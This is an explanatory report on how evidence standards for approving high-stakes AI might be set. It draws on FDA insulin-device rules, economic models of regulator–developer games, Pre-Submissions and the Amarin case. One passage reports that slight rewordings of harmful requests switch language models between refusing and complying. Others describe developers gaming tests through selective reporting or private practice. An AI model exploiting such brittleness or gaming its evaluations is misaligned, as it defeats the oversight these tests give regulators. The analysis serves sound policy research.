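# Negotiated and prescribed evidence standards for approving high-stakes AI

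## What is decided when an evidence standard is set, and who decides it?

In many industries, such as those making medicines, aircraft and some medical devices, a developer may not sell a product until it has shown that the product is safe enough. An evidence standard is the set of tests, methods and pass marks used to decide whether the developer has shown this. In some fields the regulator and the developer agree on the standard case by case, while in others an authority sets it in advance for everyone.

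The choice has become a practical one for artificial intelligence. At a US congressional hearing in 2023, the emeritus professor Gary Marcus called for an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines and many medical devices can be sold in the United States. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) list similar proposals from Microsoft and campaign groups, and complain that the debate has mostly relied on vague metaphors. This section therefore begins with one product.

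Suppose a company has built an AI model that tells hospital nurses how many units of insulin to inject, based on a patient's weight, recent meals and glucose readings. Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358* describes a real FDA class of similar devices, which take in glucose data and recommend changes to insulin therapy. Before anyone can say the model passed, someone has to decide which hazard matters, what test will reveal it, which patients to test the model on, what result counts as a pass, who does the testing, and what happens if the model fails.

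### The parts of an evidence standard

Too much insulin can lower a patient's blood sugar enough to cause a seizure or death within hours, while too little causes harm more slowly. If the standard covers only overdoses, a model that regularly gives too little will pass, and if it covers only single doses, it will miss small errors that add up over a week's stay. Nurses may also stop checking a tool that is nearly always right, a risk that comes as much from how the ward works as from the model.

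The test needs a measure, and accuracy, the obvious choice, can mislead badly. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin-cancer app whose maker claims 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program which always answered "no cancer" would score about as well. The dosing model would also be 99.8% accurate if it were right for 998 patients in 1,000 and recommended ten times the proper dose for the other two. A developer can give the worse kind of mistake a larger penalty, but somebody has to choose how much larger. In the melanoma case, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, that means weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, and some people deny that the two belong on one scale.

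Setting an evidence standard also involves deciding which patients the model is tested on. Results from adults in one city hospital reveal little about children or pregnant women. A developer can balance the test group by sex, ethnicity, age and medical outcome, but balancing on all of them at once takes a very large dataset. A smaller one may have the right share of women and the right share of Black patients but include hardly any Black women. If some of a patient's records are used for training and others for testing, the test no longer shows how the model performs on new patients.

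Setting an evidence standard includes deciding how well the model must perform, such as whether it must match the average nurse or the best specialist. The answer depends partly on the model's job. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that a system replacing a dermatologist's check-ups ought to beat dermatologists, while one that only assists general practitioners might be held to a lower standard. In aviation, a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, find no major AI framework that sets any such figure for acceptable risk. They propose that a public authority first set the tolerable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to, which is a value judgement. A statistical tool would then compute an upper bound on the model's failure rate, which is an engineering task.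 They acknowledge that their tool covers random disturbances but not deliberate attacks, and that it relies on a statistical assumption that does not hold for every kind of input. Splitting the work this way is still useful because different people can set the tolerable probability and calculate the bound.

An evidence standard determines who tests the model, which could be the company itself, a laboratory it hires or a government team. It must also specify whether the company may retrain a model that fails and try again. Unlimited retries weaken any test, because a bad model with a 5% chance of passing on each attempt has a 64% chance of passing at least once in twenty independent attempts.

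### Negotiated and prescribed standards

A negotiated standard is an evidence standard that the regulator and one developer agree on for one product. The maker of the dosing model would propose a trial and a pass mark to the FDA, and whatever they agreed on would apply only to that model. Drug companies can get part of such an agreement in writing through a Special Protocol Assessment, in which the FDA accepts the design of a trial before the company runs it.

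A prescribed standard is one that an authority fixes in advance for every product in a class. The company and its competitors would all face the same test and pass mark, set by people who may never have heard of any of these firms.

In a third arrangement, common in AI law, the developer settles the points alone. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" but specifies no metric or number. Providers must choose their metrics and justify them in their documentation. Certain products, including many medical devices, need an outside assessor, but in most cases providers may assess their own compliance, against a pass mark that was neither negotiated nor prescribed.

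Most regimes mix negotiated and prescribed standards, sometimes within one treatment. Automated insulin delivery links a wearable glucose sensor to software that calculates the dose and controls a pump. The FDA regulates both the sensor and the software through special controls. It publishes these requirements for a new type of device, and later devices of that type must meet them.

The requirements for the sensor include exact figures. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) placed these sensors under special controls, and Innolitics (2022), a page on one such sensor, reproduces the text. The controls set a separate requirement for readings below 70 milligrams per decilitre, the dangerous low range. The maker must calculate what share of those readings in adults fall within 15 milligrams per decilitre of the true blood value, and the lower one-sided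 95% confidence bound on that share must exceed 85%. Because the requirement applies to the confidence bound, a smaller study needs a higher observed share to pass. If the readings are independent, a maker with 200 of them needs about 179 inside the margin, or nearly 90%, while a maker with 2,000 needs about 1,727, or just over 86%.

The rule for the dosing software is looser. The FDA created the software's class in December 2019 at one applicant's request, then wrote the terms into the regulations for later applicants. Those terms require clinical data, but in the text that Innolitics reproduces, the performance the data must demonstrate is "appropriate, as determined by FDA". The FDA therefore decides how good the performance must be for each application, which in practice lets each maker discuss that requirement with the agency.

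European standards may end up with similar layers. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) starts from the premise that no performance threshold makes sense across all sectors. General standards would therefore supply methods and forms of evidence, and narrower standards, such as those for clinical decision support, would add metrics and thresholds. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that standards will go that far. They expect standards to cover procedure and leave the hard choices to developers and, eventually, enforcement agencies.

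A rule can also specify the level of harm that justifies blocking a model but leave most other questions open. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was circulating a draft bill in October 2026 that would let the US government block a model only over an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. These thresholds would be the same for every developer, though one of those developers proposed them. Someone would still have to decide what evidence shows that such a threat exists.

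### Binding, public, independent: separate questions

A prescribed standard need not be compulsory, though people often take the two words to mean the same thing. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that creates a legal presumption of compliance for anyone who follows it. It is the same for every company, but companies may ignore it and demonstrate compliance some other way. Voluntary commitments can be uniform too. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have all agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place a month later. None of the companies has a legal duty to meet these shared deadlines.

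A fixed standard also does not have to be public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, calls for a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. Every developer could face the same standard without outsiders being able to read it. Conversely, a regulator could agree on terms with one company in private and then publish them.

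Another decision is who runs the tests. The makers of glucose sensors run their own studies against the FDA's figures. For advanced AI, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three US legislative proposals from late 2026 that differ on this point. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations. Government testers are not guaranteed to be independent either. According to *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026), staff at the US government's AI testing centre, formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, were informally reporting to a White House office.

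### Approval and its two errors

Under approval regulation, a developer may not release a product until an authority has accepted the evidence for it. Carpenter and Ezell divide this regime into compulsory testing and a veto, and argue that each strengthens the other. Because the regulator can refuse approval, companies run more tests and keep closer to the methods it wants. The tests give the regulator grounds for its decision. A company with other products in development has another reason to behave well, because it will need the same regulator's approval again.

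All this depends on conditions that medicines meet. The product and the firm are identifiable, there are known ways to measure harm, and outsiders can observe both testing and development. The dosing model meets most of these conditions. A general-purpose model fits them less well. Other companies may alter it and build it into their own products, so it is hard to say where the regulated product begins and ends or what harms it might cause.

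Many AI regimes review models or require developers to disclose test results, but have no power to refuse release. A 2023 US order, since rescinded, required developers to report certain results to the government but did not require approval for release. The 2026 order does not require licensing either. All three of the late-2026 proposals would let the government block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would establish full approval regulation. A government without a formal veto may still be able to restrict a model through other powers. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the White House used export controls in 2026 to restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable, and the company then shut off access for weeks.

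An authority with a veto can err by approving a dangerous product or by refusing a safe one. With the same amount of evidence, a looser pass mark makes the first error more likely and the second less likely. Suppose a good dosing model recommends a dangerous dose for one patient in 1,000, a bad one does so for one in 100, and a model passes if it recommends no dangerous doses for 300 test patients. The bad model passes about 5% of the time, and the good one fails about 26% of the time. If the authority instead tolerates one dangerous dose, the good model fails only about 4% of the time, but the bad one passes about 20% of the time. More evidence can reduce both errors; with 3,000 patients and a limit of ten dangerous doses, each error rate falls below one in 1,000. But the larger trial costs more and takes longer, and in the meantime patients go without a model that may be better than what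 they have.

Approving a harmful model also draws more attention than refusing a helpful one, because patients who are harmed can complain, while patients whom the refused model would have helped rarely find out.

There is reason to worry about both errors with AI. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which small changes to the wording or format of a harmful request switched leading language models between refusing and complying 5 to 20% of the time, so a model could pass a benchmark and still be unsafe in use. The Cato Institute's complaint about the Fable episode concerns the opposite error. It says nobody outside knew what had made the model too dangerous to offer, or what would make it safe enough. If so, outsiders cannot tell whether the restriction was a mistake.

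### Four yardsticks

Error rates would be the best measure of an evidence standard, but they are hard to observe, especially for products that never reach the market. Four properties that are easier to observe can serve as proxies.

Resistance to capture comes first because it affects whether the other three last. Regulatory capture means steering regulation toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. The maker of the dosing model might persuade an FDA reviewer to accept a lower standard for its own trial, or it might send its engineers to the committee that writes the standard for everyone. Which route is easier is partly an empirical question.

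A standard's ability to handle new capabilities matters because products change faster than rules. If the next version of an insulin-dosing model also adjusts blood thinners, even a carefully written test that covers only insulin won't measure the new risk.

Transparency concerns who can find out what the tests were, what the pass mark was and how the model performed. Hospitals deciding whether to buy it want to know this, and so do patients and rival firms.

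Consistency between developers means that two models with the same error rates get the same verdict, whoever made them. A standard can be consistent and still be bad, since an authority that applies one badly chosen pass mark to every company will repeat the same mistake each time.

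## When does theory favour fixing the bar in advance?

Working out a good pass mark takes experts, pilot studies and a lot of argument. An authority can do that work once for a whole class of products, or repeat some of it each time a company applies. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses the economics of this choice in law. In Kaplow's terms, a rule, such as a speed limit, has its content before anyone acts, while a standard, such as a duty to drive carefully, gets its content afterwards, when a court judges what somebody did. Despite its name, a prescribed standard is a rule in this sense. A negotiated standard falls somewhere in between, because the regulator works out the content for one product at a time, but often before the company runs its trial.

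### Counting the applications

A rule fixed in advance usually costs more to write, because its drafters must settle questions that may never come up. It then saves money on each application, since officials have less to decide and companies need less advice about what they must do. If the extra drafting cost is D and the saving per application is s, fixing the test in advance saves money overall once the number of applications exceeds D/s.

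In a hypothetical case, a prescribed test costs $20 million more to write than a general requirement and saves $2 million per application, so it breaks even at 10 applications. With 50 applications, it saves $80 million after the extra drafting cost. With six, the authority and the companies together are $8 million worse off than if they had decided case by case.

Only applications that arrive before the test goes out of date count towards the 10 needed to break even. If each of the six AI companies that have agreed to hire outside auditors submitted two models a year, the test would have to stay useful for ten months to pay for itself. If each submitted only one, it would have to last twenty months. A revised test needs fewer applications to break even if it reuses much of the old one. For example, a second edition that costs $10 million instead of $20 million breaks even at five models.

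The calculation so far leaves out mistakes. Suppose that in one application in twenty the fixed test makes a mistake that an individual review would have avoided, and that each mistake costs $30 million. Mistakes then cost an average of $1.5 million per application, which cuts the saving by three quarters and raises the break-even point from 10 applications to 40. A more detailed rule might avoid some of those mistakes, but it would increase D. Kaplow treats how detailed a standard is as a separate question from when it is set. For example, a prescribed standard can have different pass marks for different uses, and a negotiated test can be very crude.

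Kaplow also argues that if a company can find out cheaply what a rule requires, it is more likely to follow that rule than a requirement whose meaning emerges only when its conduct is judged. For an AI developer, that could mean building a safeguard during development instead of arguing about it just before release.

### Who applies when the bar moves

The break-even calculation assumes that the same products are submitted wherever the bar is set. In practice, companies consider the bar when deciding whether to apply, and a lower bar can attract worse products.

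*Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) models that decision as a game between a regulator and a company that knows whether its product is any good. The regulator first announces how it will decide from the trial data. The company then chooses whether to run a trial at an unrecoverable cost of c. If the data clear the bar, the regulator approves the product and the company earns R, even if the product is worthless.

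Let p be the false-approval rate, the chance that a worthless product passes. A company with a worthless product expects to gain pR − c from running a trial, where R is the profit from approval and c is the cost of the trial, so the trial is profitable on average whenever p is greater than c/R. If the trial costs $50 million and approval brings a profit of $1 billion, that threshold is 5%. At a false-approval rate of 4%, the company loses $10 million on average and does better not to run the trial. If it negotiates a more lenient measure that raises the rate to 10%, it gains $50 million on average.

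A company with a good product cares much less about small changes in the bar. If it has an 80% chance of passing, it expects to gain $750 million and will apply anyway. So the bar affects which companies apply before any data exist, and this can matter more than the test itself. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the test stays the same but the value of approval changes. The trial costs $10 million, and 5% of worthless drugs and 80% of effective ones pass. If approval is worth $100 million, no company submits a drug it knows to be worthless, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, companies submit worthless drugs too, and if there are twenty of these for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs are worthless.

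How much a regulator should worry about this depends on how many bad products companies could submit. Tetenov argues that good ideas are scarce while the supply of bad ones may be almost unlimited, since anyone could invent thousands of useless education reforms. A regulator that knows nothing about the mix of good and bad products, and wants to limit the worst case, should then keep the false-approval rate below c/R. If it knows something about the mix, it should be more lenient. Tetenov (2017) shows in lecture slides on the same theory, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, that such a regulator lets some slightly harmful products through in exchange for approving more good ones. But the mix is hard to learn once a deterrent is in place, because the companies it deters never apply. A regulator that sees few bad applications therefore can't conclude that relaxing the bar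 would be safe.

This argument requires only that the company know the bar before it spends the money, which a negotiated standard could also provide. The bar can differ between products, and the limit c/R varies so much that a uniform bar is bound to be wrong for many of them. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, puts the limit at around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the last and most expensive stage before a drug's approval, based on a trial cost of $119.2 million and a profit of $802 million given in the slides. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn about 5.5 times as much, which lowers their limit to 2.7%.

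Bates and colleagues calculated how much a company could expect to gain or lose by submitting a placebo under three simplified versions of the FDA's drug review. They assumed a total trial cost of $50 million, towards the low end of published estimates, because a company that knew its drug was a placebo would choose small, cheap trials. The table gives the results.

| What the company must show | Chance a placebo passes | Approval worth $1bn | Approval worth $10bn | Approval worth $100bn |
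|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in both of two trials | 0.0625% | −$49m | −$44m | +$13m |
| Success in one trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45m | $0 | +$450m |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1m | +$444m | +$4.9bn |

The version in the bottom row is looser than the FDA's usual practice, though Bates and colleagues point out that the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one of two trials produced a statistically significant result. Even the strictest version fails to deter a company from seeking approval for a placebo when approval is worth $100 billion.

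Bates and colleagues propose fixing the condition and leaving the bar open. Each contract caps how much a company may earn, depending on the trial results, and the regulator requires only that the average cap for a worthless product be no higher than c. With c at $50 million, a company could choose a 5% false-approval rate and a cap of $1 billion, or a 10% rate and a cap of $500 million. Bates and colleagues prove that a set of contracts gives the regulator the best worst case if and only if every contract in it meets this condition. If the public benefit also rises in proportion to the company's permitted earnings, the regulator does best to accept any contract that meets the condition. In medicine, the regulator would need new powers, because the FDA does not cap prices or profits. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) describes a regulator that uses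 trial results to decide how widely a company may market a treatment, which would limit earnings less directly.

### Keeping a promise about the bar

Deterrence works only if companies believe that the regulator will stick to its announced bar. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) examined what happens when the regulator can't make that commitment. In their model, a company pays for research, and both sides see the results as they arrive and update their estimate of the chance that the product is good. The company can give up at any time, and the regulator can approve the product or wait for more evidence.

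Suppose a regulator gains 1 from approving a good product and loses 4 from approving a bad one. It breaks even on approval when it is 80% sure the product is good, since 0.8 × 1 equals 0.2 × 4. But a regulator that cannot commit to this bar in advance will wait for more evidence, perhaps until it is 95% sure, because the company is paying for the research and the regulator loses nothing by waiting. The company expects this and abandons doubtful products early, including some that further research would have shown to be good.

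A regulator that can commit does better by promising a lower bar, say 90%. These percentages are invented, but Henry and Ottaviani prove their order. A small reduction from the regulator's preferred bar does the regulator almost no harm, and the extra research it encourages brings a real gain. The company also benefits, because approval is easier to reach. The promised bar is more lenient than the one open-ended review would produce, contrary to the common assumption that a fixed bar must be tougher.

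In this model, the more promising a product looks at the outset, the higher the bar the regulator should commit to, within limits. This supports binding agreements about single products as much as it supports a common test. It also means that the regulator will be tempted to break its promise, because after some good results it would prefer a higher bar than the one it promised. By then the company has already spent the money. The FDA's withdrawal of its written agreement with the drug company Amarin shows that such promises can fail in practice.

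Commitment is not always best for society as a whole, which in this model means the regulator's payoff plus the company's. If research is free and nobody minds waiting, a committed regulator reaches the ideal outcome. If research is expensive enough, Henry and Ottaviani find that society does better when the company decides when to stop testing and then makes a single take-it-or-leave-it request. A regulator with more power ignores the company's costs and profits, so it demands too much evidence, and companies abandon too many good products. Delay can have the same effect. They also consider a regulator that does count the company's costs, which may sometimes want to commit to a stricter bar than it would otherwise use, to discourage pointless testing of unpromising drugs.

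Henry and Ottaviani keep the committed bar fixed throughout the research. *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) lets the bar move and finds that the regulator should only ever lower it. The regulator starts with a constant bar. If bad results bring the company to the point of quitting, the regulator lowers the bar just enough to keep the research going, and doesn't raise it again even if results improve. Once the evidence is so poor that further concessions aren't worthwhile, the regulator lets the research end.

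A second trial has much the same effect. If a regulator scores evidence in points, starting from zero, and approves at 10, a first trial that goes badly might end at −6. If the regulator then allows a second trial and again asks for a gain of 10 points, the company can win approval with a total of 4, less than half the evidence originally required. Products approved after long testing should therefore turn out to be bad more often than products approved quickly.

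McClellan sees the same logic in the FDA's 2018 proposal to drop one criterion for success in trials of Alzheimer's drugs, after repeated failures had discouraged companies from investing. The example fits the main model only loosely, because those failures involved many different drugs and the model has only one. Still, it shows why it can be hard to tell whether a regulator that lowers the bar after bad results has given in to the industry or is trying to get evidence that nobody would otherwise produce.

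The answer changes again if the company starts out knowing more than the regulator. Every company has a reason to call its product promising if doing so earns it a lower bar. McClellan shows that the regulator can sometimes make such claims believable by offering a fast track, in which the bar is low at first but becomes much higher if early results fall below a set level. A company that is bluffing thinks bad early results are more likely than an honest company does, so the threat of a higher bar deters it more.

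The ability to commit becomes essential when companies have private information, because the regulator may have to offer less optimistic companies a bar so low that it would rather refuse a product that reaches it. It has to approve the product anyway, or no company will be candid with it next time. When both sides start with the same information, McClellan finds that the best outcome can arise even without a binding promise.

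A bar can move and still deter companies from testing worthless products. In Tetenov's model, a company that would expect to lose money on one trial of a worthless product would also expect to lose money on several, because it pays the full cost each time. A regulator can therefore offer a second trial without attracting companies that know their products are worthless, provided the second trial costs them as much as the first.

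### Testing the assumptions on AI

The formula c/R is only useful if the regulator knows both numbers. For an advanced AI model, R, the value of approval, might be anywhere from the value of a small improvement on the company's last product to that of leading an entire market, and a company bargaining over the bar has an incentive to understate it. The company has already spent the training money by the time it submits a finished model, so c covers only the tests and the delay. If those cost $5 million and approval is worth $5 billion, the false-approval rate must stay below 0.1%.

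That figure is hard to meet. The bad insulin-dosing model from earlier recommends a dangerous dose for one patient in 100. If the test allows no dangerous doses, the regulator needs 688 patients to hold that model's chance of passing to 0.1%. The good model, which is ten times safer, will then fail about half the time. A larger trial that tolerated a few errors would again help, and its extra cost is partly an advantage here because a higher c raises the limit.

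A regulator could also change c and R directly, as Tetenov suggests for agencies stuck with conventional pass marks. At a 5% false-approval rate and a $5 billion prize, an application fee of $245 million on top of the $5 million of testing would remove the gain from bluffing. McClellan finds that costlier research can help a regulator when companies have private information, since it makes bluffing more expensive. But a fee that size would also keep out small companies with good models.

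Penalties after release are another way to reduce what a bad model earns. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani study how to combine approval before release with later withdrawal and legal liability. If the authority could catch a bad model early enough to cut its earnings from $5 billion to $1 billion, the limit would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%. This works for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but no authority can take back a model once the company has published its weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it.

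Deterrence also assumes that the company knows what it is selling, but AI developers are often unsure whether a model is dangerous. Tetenov shows that under certain statistical conditions the same bar still deters companies that expect their own product to do more harm than good. It does not deter a company that wrongly believes its model is safe, so the test itself has to catch the problem. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) adds that large profits encourage companies to run trials even when they doubt that a drug works, which raises the regulator's error rate. Companies' appetite for risk matters too. Bates and colleagues show that cautious companies with worthless products still don't apply, though some with good products may not apply either. A start-up risking the last of its investors' money might apply at odds that would deter an established firm.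 The exact limit is therefore unreliable for AI, but the direction of the effect holds as long as developers know something about their models that the regulator doesn't.

The models mostly treat quality as one thing that a trial can measure, but an AI model may be safe in one respect and dangerous in another. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, study approval when one research project tests several claims, and find that the right correction depends on how costs grow with the number of claims. Suppose a $50 million trial tests ten possible uses of a product, each worth $1 billion if approved. At a 5% false-approval rate for each use, a product that is worthless for all ten earns $500 million on average, so the rate per use would have to fall to 0.5% to keep average earnings from exceeding the cost of the trial. If every use needed its own $50 million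 trial, 5% would still be enough. Adding one more benchmark to an AI evaluation often costs very little, so the strict correction is the relevant one when a company can profit from any single success.

A hazard that no test covers is a worse problem. A model that is dangerous only in that respect would be wrongly approved as often as an ordinary good model passes, perhaps 80% of the time or more. Tightening the other tests hardly helps. The commitment results don't help much either, because a regulator that has promised to approve any model that passes may have promised to approve this one.

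McClellan's model also depends on honest reporting. It requires companies to register trials in advance and the regulator to be able to verify the results, conditions that drug trials broadly meet. If a company can pick which results to report, the real false-approval rate is higher than the official one. Selective reporting that turned a 5% rate into 10% would be worth the same $50 million to the company as bargaining the bar down. McCloskey and Michaillat, in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, raise the bar to allow for the manipulation they expect. This preserves the approach, but the regulator has to estimate how much manipulation there will be. *Persuasion Bias in Science*, a laboratory experiment, found that researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate how they selected samples.

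Letting companies repeat a test cheaply does similar damage. Suppose a worthless product has a 5% chance of approval, a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion. The expected gain from one attempt is zero, as it is from twenty attempts at full price. But if each attempt after the first costs only $1 million, because the company has already built the test equipment, permission to try up to twenty times is worth about $580 million. An AI developer with a copy of the official test can practise in private for even less. Publishing the exact test early therefore carries a risk that publishing a medical trial design mostly doesn't, since no drug company can run a large trial on patients thousands of times.

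The case for one common test is weaker when there are only a few developers. The cost of drafting the test is spread over fewer applications. Tetenov's argument for the strictest bar also relies on an endless supply of worthless proposals, which looks less plausible when each proposal takes an enormous investment to build. Many models could still be unsafe, though, if safety is hard to achieve and most models lack it by default.

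The benefit of a binding promise does not depend on the number of companies in the same way, because Henry and Ottaviani's model has only one. But a regulator that oversees few companies may find it harder to make them believe the promise. McClellan argues that the FDA can keep its promises fairly easily because it reviews so many drugs, and breaking an agreement on one would harm its dealings with companies over the next. A regulator with three or four developers has fewer future reviews to protect and may feel much more pressure over each decision, so a statute or an enforceable contract would have to provide more of the credibility that the FDA gets from its reputation.

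## How do medical regulators agree on evidence with developers?

Before paying for a trial, a developer wants to know what evidence the regulator will require. The FDA has separate processes for device makers and drug companies. Device makers can ask for advice, which the agency tries to stick to but may revise. Drug companies can also ask for a written agreement on a trial's design, which US law protects more strongly. The FDA can still withdraw such an agreement, as it did with Amarin's in 2013.

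### Asking about a device

Suppose the maker of the insulin-dosing model plans to compare the model's doses with those chosen by a panel of diabetes specialists, and wants to know whether the FDA will accept the panel's doses as the right answers. It can file a Pre-Submission, a formal request for feedback before a device application. The FDA's *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (2025) describes the current procedure. Filing is voluntary, and the company doesn't have to apply for anything afterwards.

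The company sends a description of the device, the patients it is meant for, a history of its dealings with the agency on the product, and the type of application it plans to submit. If special controls already cover the device, it may help to explain how the company plans to meet them. The company also sends its questions. The FDA finds it hard to deal with more than three or four substantial topics at once, and recommends no more than seven to ten questions in total. The dosing company might ask about its specialist panel, its mix of patients, its statistical plan and its defences against hackers. The agency estimates that such a request takes an average of 137 hours to prepare.

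A good question is about a specific proposal, such as whether the planned measure of success suits the intended use. The FDA discourages open-ended questions like "What should my clinical study design be?" because it lacks the staff to design studies for companies. It also won't say in advance whether it would approve the device, and it won't review a company's data early, though it may help interpret confusing preliminary results.

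So the company writes the first draft of its own evidence standard, and the agency comments on it. This gives the company some control over what the two discuss. FDA tries to limit this advantage by warning that its silence on topics the company didn't ask about does not count as acceptance. If the dosing company asks only about overdoses, the agency can still demand evidence about underdoses when the application arrives.

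The FDA also advises companies not to ask about performance tests while the design is still changing, which is difficult advice to follow for software that is regularly retrained. A predetermined change control plan partly addresses this problem by describing changes that a company wants to make after approval. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The dosing company could propose, for example, to put a retrained model into use if it passes the original tests on a new set of patients. The agency strongly recommends a Pre-Submission before a company files such a plan.

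After a company's request arrives, the FDA has 15 days to check that it is complete. It must send written feedback within 70 days, or five days before the meeting if that comes sooner. If the company wants a meeting, it usually takes place between day 70 and day 75 and lasts an hour. Reviewers are unlikely to respond to new data presented at the meeting, because they won't have had time to study them. The company drafts the minutes within 15 days, and the FDA can edit them. If they disagree about what they settled, the final minutes can record the disagreement.

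The advice doesn't strictly bind the company or the FDA. The company may ignore it, although its application should explain why. The FDA intends to keep to its advice as long as the application matches what the company described and there is no important new issue, such as a newly discovered risk or a change in medical practice. If the FDA changes its position, it must document the reason and get a manager's agreement. A company that hasn't started its study within a year should check that the advice still holds. The guidance that sets out these terms is also non-binding. The FDA generally keeps even the existence of a request confidential.

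Companies use the procedure heavily. According to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, the agency received 4,087 Pre-Submissions in the year to September 2024 and answered 4,033 (99%) of them on time, against a target of 80%. The next year it received 4,198, compared with 3,465 applications of the most common type, in which a company argues that its device is equivalent to one already on the market. By the end of September 2025, it had met the deadline for 97% of that year's Pre-Submissions that had come due, with 626 still pending. A company can make several requests about one device, so these figures don't show what share of applicants seek advice before applying.

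They also measure only speed. Seventy days may be reasonable for a hip implant, but two full rounds of questions would take 140 days, a large part of the useful life of some AI models. MedTech Dive reports that by the end of 2027 the FDA plans to introduce a faster route for focused follow-up questions, with a written answer within 45 days. Using it for the second round would cut the total to 115 days.

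### A written agreement about a trial

Congress created the Special Protocol Assessment in 1997. Before then, as Amarin later put it, companies could spend years and millions of dollars on trials only for the FDA to change its advice about what it required. The procedure doesn't cover devices, which have their own type of agreement meeting.

FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) lists the studies that qualify for assessment. The most important are trials meant to provide the main evidence that a drug works. Companies can also submit animal studies of cancer risk, shelf-life tests, and trials comparing a biosimilar, a close copy of a biological medicine, with the original. Animal tests of a treatment also qualify when a human trial would be unethical, as with treatments for nerve agent exposure. Each request covers one protocol, the detailed plan for a study. The company must normally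 discuss the drug's development with the agency first, and a clinical trial that has already begun does not qualify.

The FDA aims to answer within 45 days. It can settle small problems with the company during that time, but if the company submits a substantially different plan, the 45 days start again. The agency may also consult outside experts, usually in private, which can delay its reply. It then sends a letter stating whether it agrees. A company that gets a refusal can revise the protocol, ask for a meeting or run the trial anyway. The FDA will still judge the results on their merits, so agreement gives the company some protection, but the trial can go ahead without it.

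An agreement covers the critical parts of the design, including who can enter the trial, what dose they receive, what the trial measures and how the company will analyse the results. It leaves out minor details and, more importantly, the final decision. Even if a company follows the agreement exactly and gets a positive result, the FDA could still find that the side effects outweigh the benefit or that one trial isn't enough. In the terms used for the dosing model, the agreement fixes the test and the measure but only part of the pass mark.

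Once the trial has begun, the law allows only two ways to change the agreement. The company can consent in writing, or the director of the responsible FDA division can decide that a "substantial scientific issue" essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness has emerged since testing began. The FDA must offer the company a meeting about that issue, and the company can appeal to more senior officials.

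The FDA gives examples of what might qualify, such as a new safety concern, a major shift in how doctors diagnose a disease, or data that cast doubt on whether the agreed measure matters to patients. False or missing information in the company's request could also qualify. The agency's examples also include a broader category, a "reevaluation or improved understanding" of relevant science, so it might not need a decisive new result if it comes to interpret existing evidence differently. The agreement also stops binding the FDA if the company substantively changes the protocol without permission.

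Few companies seek this protection. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* reports 107 requests in the year to September 2024, of which the agency answered 102 within 45 days. Companies revised and resubmitted 19 protocols, three of them twice. Requests rose to 133 the following year, when drug companies also asked for more than 5,000 meetings with the FDA. Many of those meetings had nothing to do with trial design, but most discussion of evidence between drug companies and the agency probably still ends without a legally protected agreement.

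### Amarin and the triglyceride endpoint

Amarin makes Vascepa, a purified omega-3 fatty acid that lowers triglycerides, which are fats in the blood. People with high triglycerides have more heart attacks, and many doctors prescribed drugs to lower triglycerides in the hope of preventing some of them. To test directly whether a drug does this, a company has to follow thousands of patients for years and count heart attacks and strokes. A trial that only measures triglycerides can be far smaller and finish in months. In that trial, the triglyceride level is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about.

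In July 2009 the FDA signed a Special Protocol Assessment for ANCHOR, a trial of the short kind. ANCHOR would test Vascepa in patients who were already taking statins, the standard cholesterol drugs, but still had triglycerides between 200 and 499 milligrams per decilitre. Success meant lowering triglycerides. Amarin's *Complaint*, from its 2015 lawsuit against the FDA, gives the company's account of what followed.

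Both parties knew nobody had proved that lowering triglycerides in these patients prevents heart attacks. The FDA therefore required Amarin to start a second, much longer trial, REDUCE-IT, which would count heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The agency would not consider an application based on ANCHOR until REDUCE-IT had enrolled at least half its patients. Amarin says this requirement cost it more than $100 million and caused a delay of over 16 months.

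ANCHOR succeeded. By April 2011 Amarin had shown that Vascepa lowered triglycerides, and the trial met all of its secondary goals too. But three trials of other drugs were undermining the reason for caring about the result:

- ACCORD-Lipid, published in March 2010, tested a fenofibrate, another triglyceride-lowering drug, in people with type 2 diabetes. Adding it to a statin did not reduce major cardiovascular events.
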